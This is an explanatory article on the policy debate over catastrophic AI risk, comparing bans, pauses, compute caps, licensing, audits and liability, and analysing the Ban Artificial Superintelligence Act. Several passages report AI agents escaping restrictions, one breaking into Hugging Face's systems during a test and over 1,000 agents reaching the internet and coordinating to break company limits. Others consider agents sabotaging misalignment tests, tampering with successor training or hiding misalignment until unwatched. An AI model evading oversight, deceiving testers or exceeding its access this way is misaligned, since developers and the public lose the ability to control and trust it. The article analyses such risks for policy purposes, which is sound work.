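# Restricting AI development or requiring safe design: the policy debate over AI risk

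## What can be limited and what can be required

The policy debate over catastrophic AI risk is about how governments and companies should respond to the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. It centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Some participants want limits on development itself, such as bans, pauses or caps on computing power. Others want development to continue under technical safeguards, testing and legal liability. A third group wants companies to slow down until safeguards catch up.

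The matter remains unsettled at the federal level in the United States. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, signed an accord with President Donald Trump. It consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. As the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats will have a new chance to legislate when they take control of Congress in January, though Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

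### The life of a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages, which overlap in practice. Staff first collect and clean the training data, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Pretraining follows, the first and most expensive stage of training. The model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and lawmakers often use it as a rough proxy for capability.

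The developer then refines the model through further training, called post-training, by training it on selected examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Engineers add other components, such as filters that block harmful requests and software that lets the model browse the web or run programs. A model that uses such software to pursue a goal over many steps, with little supervision, is called an AI agent. Finally, the developer deploys the system, either inside the company (internal deployment) or for outside customers. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model.

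Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and access to a capable model, so it arises mainly after a developer releases the model or someone steals its weights. Publishing the weights is the hardest step to undo because nobody can recall them. It also makes safeguards easier to remove and leaves the developer unable to see how people use the model. Accidents, such as flawed code or misleading advice, can arise wherever someone relies on a model's output, including inside the company that developed it. Agents make accidents more dangerous because they act before a person can intervene.

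Loss of control can begin before anyone outside the company uses a model. Training may leave a model with goals that its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The developer may then give that model the same access as an employee. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them, and by November 2026 this was common practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time. It estimates from the companies' own disclosures that staff review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. A misaligned agent with that access could tamper with the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to detect misalignment.

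Pistillo and colleagues trace the first real loss-of-control incidents, in 2026, to internal deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends before December 2025, had judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. The two assessments define loss of control differently. The report's definition covers systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Pistillo and colleagues also count "bounded" events, which people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost. The 2026 incidents were bounded, so they don't establish how close current systems are to the loss of control the report describes.

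Outsiders see little of this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares it with medicine, where drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the US regulator before and during testing, well before a product reaches patients. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the usual stages of development, deployment and operation, but cautions that agents blur the boundaries between them and that tests before deployment poorly predict how agents later behave.

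### The measures, from strictest to mildest

A few decisions in this sequence are expensive or hard to reverse. Pistillo and colleagues list approving a costly pretraining run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Most proposed rules apply to one of these decisions.

| Measure | Stage at which it applies | What triggers it | What lifts it |
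|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent prohibition | Every stage, from development to use | A system has, or could easily acquire, a forbidden capability | Only repeal of the law |
| Temporary pause | Usually training; sometimes construction of data centres | The rule takes effect for a class of models or facilities | An end date, or a stated condition such as a working regulator |
| Compute cap | Pretraining, and post-training if the rule counts it | A planned training run exceeds a set number of FLOP | A decision by the authority to raise or remove the cap |
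| Licence before training | Before pretraining | A developer plans a run above a threshold | The regulator grants the licence |
| Approval before release | Between testing and release | A developer wants to offer an advanced model to others | The regulator approves that model |
| Slowed pace | Between one model and the next, especially internal deployment | A developer completes a much more capable model | The waiting period ends, or safeguards catch up |
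| Mandatory safeguards and audits | Any stage, including use | A developer or model passes a threshold of cost, revenue or capability | Nothing: the duty continues while the developer or model remains covered |
| Liability after harm | Use, with an incentive that reaches back to design | Someone suffers harm and brings a claim | A judgment or settlement ends the claim, though the duty remains |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, combines several of the stricter measures. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, a term that usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. The bill's definition is wider. It covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan the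 disempowerment of humanity, so the ban could apply to systems that many researchers would not call superintelligent. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need a federal charter, in effect a licence, to build advanced AI, and federal approval before they released a model, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Scripps News, 2026).

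A pause can also apply to the inputs to AI. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres. According to congress.wiki's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on federal safety review, labour, the environment and community approval, so a developer could not end it on its own.

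Proposals often combine compute caps with licences. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one plan that would require a licence and a written safety justification for work above set compute thresholds. The paper separates the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict post-training and inference (running a finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, restricting training is too late, and the authority must control inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which a cap on pretraining alone would miss.

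ExecutiveGov notes in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before public release. Unlike an approval requirement, this process leaves the release decision to the developer. The best-known proposal for slowing the pace of development comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

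One of the milder measures, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would require audits and assessments of developers according to their revenue and resources, and the government would license independent organisations to carry them out. A liability rule works through the courts. The section-by-section account of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* from Blackburn's Senate office describes a duty of care that would require developers to protect users from foreseeable harm when building and running an AI platform. Developers would not need official approval in advance, but expecting to pay for harm would give them a reason to add safeguards early.

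The order in the table is only approximate, because thresholds and powers matter as much as the type of rule. A compute cap far above any planned training run restrains nobody, while an audit law can stop a company if the government also holds an emergency power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

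The stage a rule targets can also determine whether it covers the event that prompted it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system after a serious incident. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists the bill's conditions. The computing used to train the system must have cost more than $100 million, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The incident must also occur outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would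 probably not cover a similar breach.

### Where the two families overlap

Most of these measures are either development restrictions or safety-by-design requirements. Development restrictions limit whether, how fast or with what resources anyone may build AI systems, regardless of the builder's safeguards. Safety-by-design requirements oblige builders to include safeguards from the start and show that they work, but don't limit capability as such.

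In practice, restrictions on development and safety requirements overlap. A regulator that licenses large training runs might refuse an application because the developer cannot show that its security would keep thieves from copying the model. The law is a safety requirement, but the refusal restricts that developer's work. A legislature might instead halt frontier training until developers demonstrate reliable control over their agents. Such a pause is also a safety requirement. If no developer can meet the condition, either law prevents anyone from training a frontier model.

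Some companies' promises combine a limit with a requirement. Sanders's Senate office quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and similar statements from Meta and OpenAI. The office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor these statements. Amodei's proposal for legislation also combines the two. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute.

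### The 2023 letter and the argument over "pause"

The open letter that brought the idea of a pause to a wide public already combined limits on development with safety requirements. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter also called for much of what supporters of safety requirements want: outside audits of shared safety protocols, a dedicated regulator, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

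In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not seek to halt AI research in general or to withdraw systems already on the market. It proposed using training compute to determine which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". It also conceded that the governance reforms would take longer than six months, and hoped that the letter would help to "channel the political will" for them.

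More than 31,000 people signed the open letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His research institute, Mila, announced this in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The leading developers did not pause. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

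Later in 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorts their positions into five groups. Nobody defended the simple six-month pause, though many had signed the letter. Critics said that companies would need about that long to prepare their next large model anyway, and that once the pause ended, developers would use the faster chips released during it to make a sudden jump in capability. Advocates of a "surgical" pause wanted to wait until just before dangerous AI arrived, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and then stop for as long as the lead over less careful rivals allowed. Advocates of a "regulatory" pause would stop development only until an agency like the US drug regulator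 could examine new models. Sanders and Casar now propose something close to this.

Others wanted a total stop because they expected future models to deceive any regulator, or to be too dangerous even to test. A fifth group opposed every version, arguing that research on controlling AI was going reasonably well and that a pause would move the work to less careful developers.

David Manheim, who took part, later wrote that the terms had been misleading and that many opponents were rejecting something different from what supporters had in mind. That observation also applies to the bills of 2026. He also came to think that most of the disagreement was about predictions, especially how hard it would be to make AI safe, and that values explained little of it. The participants shared many premises, so this may not hold for legislators or for companies with money at stake.

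### Who must prove what

The word "pause" covers many different policies, so it helps to ask whether a given measure limits capability itself, and who bears the burden when nobody knows whether a system is safe.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. If release had required a regulator's approval, each model would have waited until its developer persuaded the regulator that the safeguards were good enough. Under the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, so doubt would favour the developer. With liability alone, the release would go ahead and an injured person would have to bring a claim later. A compute cap would stop any model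 whose training exceeded the limit, however good its safeguards.

The burden of proof is separate from the limit on capability. A licensing law may place the whole burden on the developer and still let a company with good enough evidence build a model of any capability. A compute cap limits capability, at least by proxy, without requiring any evidence. The 2023 letter put the burden on developers and set it very high, since systems that followed its protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A standard that no developer can meet with existing methods limits capability in practice, even if the law never mentions it. The important question about a safety requirement is then what evidence the regulator will accept.

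## The case for prohibiting or halting development

People who want to prohibit or halt the development of the most capable AI usually argue from three premises. First, nobody has a reliable method for controlling a system far more capable than its makers. Second, the first serious failure of such a system may be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the mistake and try again. Third, competition weakens the precautions companies adopt voluntarily. Supporters conclude that development should stop until someone shows that it can continue safely.

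### Control, irreversibility and competition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has made this case for longer than most. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, set it out in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers create a modern model by running an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what the model will pursue in circumstances unlike its training. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that a superintelligent system built with current methods would have goals nobody chose, and that its pursuit of those goals would cause human extinction.

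The case for a halt can rest on the claim that nobody has yet found a way to make superintelligence safe, whether or not one exists. Yoshua Bengio, for example, holds that scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people" before anyone advances toward superintelligence, as Hardin reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

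Supporters of a halt point to recent failures to contain AI agents. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. If a company struggles to contain its present agents, there is little reason to trust it to contain far more capable ones. Still, the breach exposed weak isolation and slow monitoring, which engineers know how to improve, so it is poor evidence that no method of control could ever work.

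The case for a halt depends more on the premise that failure would be irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer changes the design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this approach fails for a system able to overpower people, because researchers can learn beforehand only from systems too weak to do so. A capable system might also behave well in tests until it no longer needed to. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks that companies without extra time for testing would more likely than not build superintelligent machines that are misaligned and able to hide it.

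Faster development could make matters worse. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes how recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, might compress years of progress into months. Thousands of researchers now work on frontier AI. Developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Investigators would then have little time between a containable failure and an uncontainable one.

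There is partial evidence for such an acceleration. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A doubling on well-specified tasks is much less than years of progress in months, and GovAI itself calls the evidence for an explosion preliminary.

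People do learn from smaller failures. Wiblin says the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. He expects that another such shock could change policy again. The irreversibility argument therefore applies only to systems that can resist correction. Its defenders answer that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first such system, so waiting for a clear warning is risky.

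Much of the evidence that competition keeps developers from pausing comes from the companies' own leaders. The findings in Sanders's data-centre bill of March 2026 quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too. Amodei said much the same about slowing down. If every developer would stop only when the others do, none stops, even when all would prefer to stop.

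Häggström (2026) gives a more recent example in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that would bind every company, but Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days on its own. Competition hasn't eliminated voluntary caution here, but the difference suggests how much competition reduces it.

### Why a slower pace does not satisfy supporters of a halt

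Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks even a long waiting period would not be enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. After the first proposal, he wrote that Amodei wants to slow to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day waiting period, he revised Amodei's proposed speed to 85 km/h.

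Häggström also estimates how much delay the promise would produce. He assumes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will develop six more generations of models before it reaches the point where it can no longer stop its AI. He also assumes that each 14-day wait delays the next generation by the full 14 days. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. He regards both assumptions as favourable to Amodei, since there may be fewer than six generations and other research would continue during each wait.

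The arithmetic shows that 14 days is very little if his picture is right, but not whether a longer delay would help. People who favour slowing down expect researchers to use the time to find out where the danger lies, whereas the driver in the metaphor sees no further into the fog by going slower.

Häggström goes further than most supporters of a ban, because he wants companies to stop whether or not their rivals do. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. Critics and supporters call this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It is in tension with the premise about competition, since a company that stops alone lets its rivals continue. Raising awareness is meant to address this problem, because governments would find it hard to ignore a leading developer that gave up its position for fear of catastrophe. The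 writer Scott Alexander has argued against the idea, while Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets two conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition on developing superintelligence. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". A system that scientists considered safe would therefore remain prohibited if the public didn't want it.

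Bengio and two other leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the statement. So did five Nobel laureates; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reported more than 50,000 signatories. The list shows that concern about superintelligence crosses political lines. It is weaker evidence that the signatories agree on a policy, because the statement doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition or how to decide when its conditions are met.

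Russell denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. He reads the statement as putting the burden of proof on developers, with a very high standard. The requirement of public support fits this reading less well, since developers cannot meet it with evidence about safety alone.

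### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the statement would lift its prohibition once the two conditions are met. The bill would also create several other restrictions.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the definition of superintelligence covers any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however well it performs at other tasks.

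A separate clause covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason reports that it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one, including inside a company. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

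The pause on "advanced" AI systems would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would depend on the regulator's readiness, not on the state of safety science. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by staffing the department quickly and writing lenient rules. A slow or hostile administration could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

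After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before beginning development. The department would issue charters, approve models before release, and monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, with support from an advisory board of AI experts. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

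People who violated or tried to circumvent these rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties would also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a developer set out to build a forbidden system. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

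The bill also addresses the fear that other countries would keep developing superintelligence. It would make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of US policy, with help from the State Department, and would use export controls for the same purpose. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Any agreement would depend on countries being able to check one another's compliance. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law.

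Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the American bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are in committee. If the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the new Congress. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he considers very hard at present levels of concern. Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence.

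Support is also uneven among people who take the risk seriously. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". In November Casar himself spoke of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes.

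### Which existing models the bill would cover

The definition of superintelligence narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The 3 September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 23 September press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, replaced "match or exceed" with "exceeds" and the broad range with "most domains".

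| Wording | What it covers | Existing models it might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Systems that outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | No released model clearly qualifies |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks | Arguably the leading general-purpose models |
| Bill as introduced, 23 September 2026 | Systems that exceed human performance across most domains | Uncertain: it depends on which humans set the standard |
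| Precursor clause of the bill | Systems with any one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | Probably several frontier models |

Whether a model exceeds "human" performance depends on which humans it is compared with. A model might know more than the average adult in most fields but less than the specialists in each. The Future of Life Institute avoids this ambiguity by requiring a system to outperform all humans. Under the sponsors' wording, a court or the new department would have to choose the comparison group, and that choice could decide whether the permanent ban covers models already on sale.

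The precursor clause makes the narrower definition matter less. In the same press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already developed.

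That conclusion is plausible, though a press release isn't a legal finding. A court might read "automate" to mean automating the whole research process, and no company says its models can do that without people. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities also suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair some models and keep them. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. But because the bill bans possessing a system with even one listed trait, companies would have little opportunity to repair one unless the department's rules allowed it.

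The pause has its own threshold, which Stan takes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The summary describes advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Landes gives the figure as "more than" 10^25, a difference that would hardly matter in practice. The figure is best read as the sponsors' account of the bill, because a court would apply the wording of the statute over any summary.

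If the threshold of 10^25 operations holds, the pause would cover models well below the current frontier. Researchers generally estimate that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets a threshold for advanced AI that is ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. The bill would also let the energy secretary propose a different definition, subject to congressional approval.

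### Restricting data centres

A legislature can avoid the problem of defining intelligence by limiting the equipment that AI needs. Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, would do this by stopping the construction and upgrading of any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. An inspector could check most of these features without knowing anything about the models inside.

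The moratorium would be hard to end, because Congress would first have to pass laws that go well beyond safety review. These laws would have to ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or receive subsidies, and that the sites create union jobs. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so even a complete solution to the control problem would not lift it by itself.

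The bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, to discourage companies from building elsewhere. Existing data centres could keep running, and developers could still train new models on the chips they already have, so the bill would limit growth in capacity without halting development. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in March, and a House version, H.R. 9442, followed in June. Both are still in committee.

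Local voters have also restricted data centres. About 45 measures on data centres appeared on US ballots in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to a Tom's Hardware count that Landes cites. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The results show that opposition to data centres can win elections, and they give legislators leverage over where companies build, but they are weak evidence of whether the same voters want to stop AI research. Sanders and Bannon both oppose the data centres, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out, but the opponents may not all agree on why.

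### Public consent as an argument

Some supporters of a ban argue that because superintelligence would affect everyone, a few companies have no right to impose it on people who haven't agreed. On this view, a company would need permission even if it could prove that its system was safe. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute complained that none of the developers "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Sanders likewise says that the public, in the United States and elsewhere, must determine the future.

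The argument explains why the statement has a second condition, but it also raises the question of how a public gives or withholds consent. People usually do so through elections, but American voters have recently chosen both a president who wants to encourage superintelligence and a Congress more inclined to regulate it. American elections also can't represent people in other countries. Supporters of a ban therefore rely heavily on opinion polls as evidence of what the public wants.

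The Future of Life Institute released a national US poll with its statement in October 2025. In it, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Hardin's announcement gives these percentages without the sample size or the exact questions. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the results by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the results, because the 95% includes everyone who did not choose unregulated development, even those who preferred ordinary regulation or had no opinion.

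Wiblin, writing after the November 2026 elections, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He doesn't name the pollsters or give the dates, samples or questions for either finding. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported on another poll, by the Associated Press and NORC with the University of Chicago's energy institute, which found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier.

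The polls suggest broad unease and little enthusiasm for leaving companies alone. They can't show majority support for the Sanders and Casar bill, because none of the reported results concerns a 20-year sentence, a pause that starts at 10^25 operations, or a halt in the United States while China continues. Someone who wants safety rules "even if they slow development" may prefer mandatory testing to any ban. People's answers might also change if they heard about a ban's drawbacks, or after another serious incident.

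### Can a law define superintelligence, and could a ban ever end?

When the statement appeared, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that it lacked details about how a moratorium would work and that implementing one would be difficult. The bill supports part of his objection. Its sponsors changed the central definition within three weeks, and their list of precursors may cover models already in use. Vagueness is especially troubling in a criminal law because researchers who risk prison for recklessness need to know which systems "could lead to" superintelligence, and experts disagree about that. Landes adds that the definition would have to survive constitutional scrutiny.

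Alexander and others replied to Ball that a statement of consensus serves a different purpose from a statute, and that public agreement on the aim gives people a reason to work out the details. Legislators still need a workable text, however, and they usually write one by regulating features that officials can check. The 1994 US assault weapons ban, for example, listed specific models and physical features instead of trying to define how dangerous a gun must be. Manufacturers responded by selling similar guns without the listed features.

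An AI law could likewise set a threshold based on training compute, power use or test results, with similar drawbacks. A low threshold would catch harmless systems, while a high one would miss dangerous systems that developers had trained more efficiently. A regulator with the power to update the threshold could reduce both errors. Because dangerous systems are hard to define, a ban would probably be broad and somewhat arbitrary. Supporters may accept this because they consider the risk of missing a dangerous system far worse.

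The other objection is that a ban with no realistic way to end it is permanent, even if it is meant to be temporary. Scientists rarely reach consensus about a technology that nobody may build, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they had. If convincing evidence of control could come only from superintelligent systems themselves, the first condition, scientific consensus, could never be met, and the ban would forgo all the benefits of superintelligence.

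Supporters respond in different ways to the objection that a ban could become permanent. Russell argues that developers of a technology that might kill everyone should have to show that it is safe, and that the difficulty of doing so does not excuse them. Others deny that a permanent ban would be much of a loss. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", because controllable tools built for particular problems could deliver the benefits people want. Sanders and Casar openly accept a permanent ban, although a later Congress could repeal theirs.

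Russell's answer works only if researchers can gather good evidence about control without building the forbidden system, for example from weaker models or from theory. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems would carry over. If they are right, the statement's first condition is very hard to meet, for the same reason that the first failure is so dangerous, and the statement's supporters have to defend a prohibition that may last indefinitely.

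## The case for safety requirements without limits on development

Many people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously would require safeguards but oppose any limit on what developers may build. They point to machines, medicines and aircraft, where the law rarely bans a whole technology but often governs how manufacturers design it.

### The engineering order of safeguards

Safety engineers prefer protections that depend as little as possible on people behaving well. The best option is to remove the hazard, for example by designing a machine without a blade. If the machine needs a blade, the engineer encloses it behind a guard that cuts the power when opened. The manufacturer relies on warnings and training only for the danger that remains. Guards can break, and warnings fail whenever a user ignores them. European machinery law requires manufacturers to follow these steps in that order.

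Product-liability law gives manufacturers a financial reason to design safer products. In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. A warning label doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have removed the danger. The test compares the product with a safer one that somebody could have made, so it is hard to apply to a technology whose makers may not know of a safer design.

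| Level | In a workshop | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Build the machine without a blade | Filter dangerous material out of the training data; train the model to behave as intended |
| Contain the hazard | Fit a guard and a cut-off switch | Limit access, monitor the model's actions, keep the ability to shut it down |
| Warn and train users | Attach labels and teach operators | Publish usage rules and known weaknesses; train staff to check outputs |

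Filtering training data comes closest to removing a hazard. Before pretraining, a developer can use automated classifiers to find and delete documents on topics such as making a virus more contagious, so that the model has less dangerous information to give an attacker. This protection also holds up better than an external filter when a model's weights are published, because anyone running their own copy can leave out the external filter. But a capable model may infer the missing facts or get them from documents that a user supplies, and filtering does little about a model's goals.

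Developers try to shape those goals through further training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic trains its models on a written "constitution" of values and principles, which Amodei says the model keeps in mind during every training task. If this works completely, it removes the hazard of unintended goals. But in a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei says it could fail because ordinary training may include situations in which bad behaviour is the logical response, and developers may notice this only in retrospect. A cautious developer would therefore contain even a model that seems well behaved.

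Containment can mean offering a model with strong hacking skills only to vetted security teams, or running an agent on computers with no route to the internet. It also includes monitoring a system and being able to stop it. According to WLRN, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend advanced systems, including by cutting off users' access. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, for guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

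Warnings are the weakest protection against misuse, since a person planning an attack has no reason to obey a usage policy. They are more useful against accidents, because a programmer who knows that a model tends to write a certain kind of insecure code can look for it.

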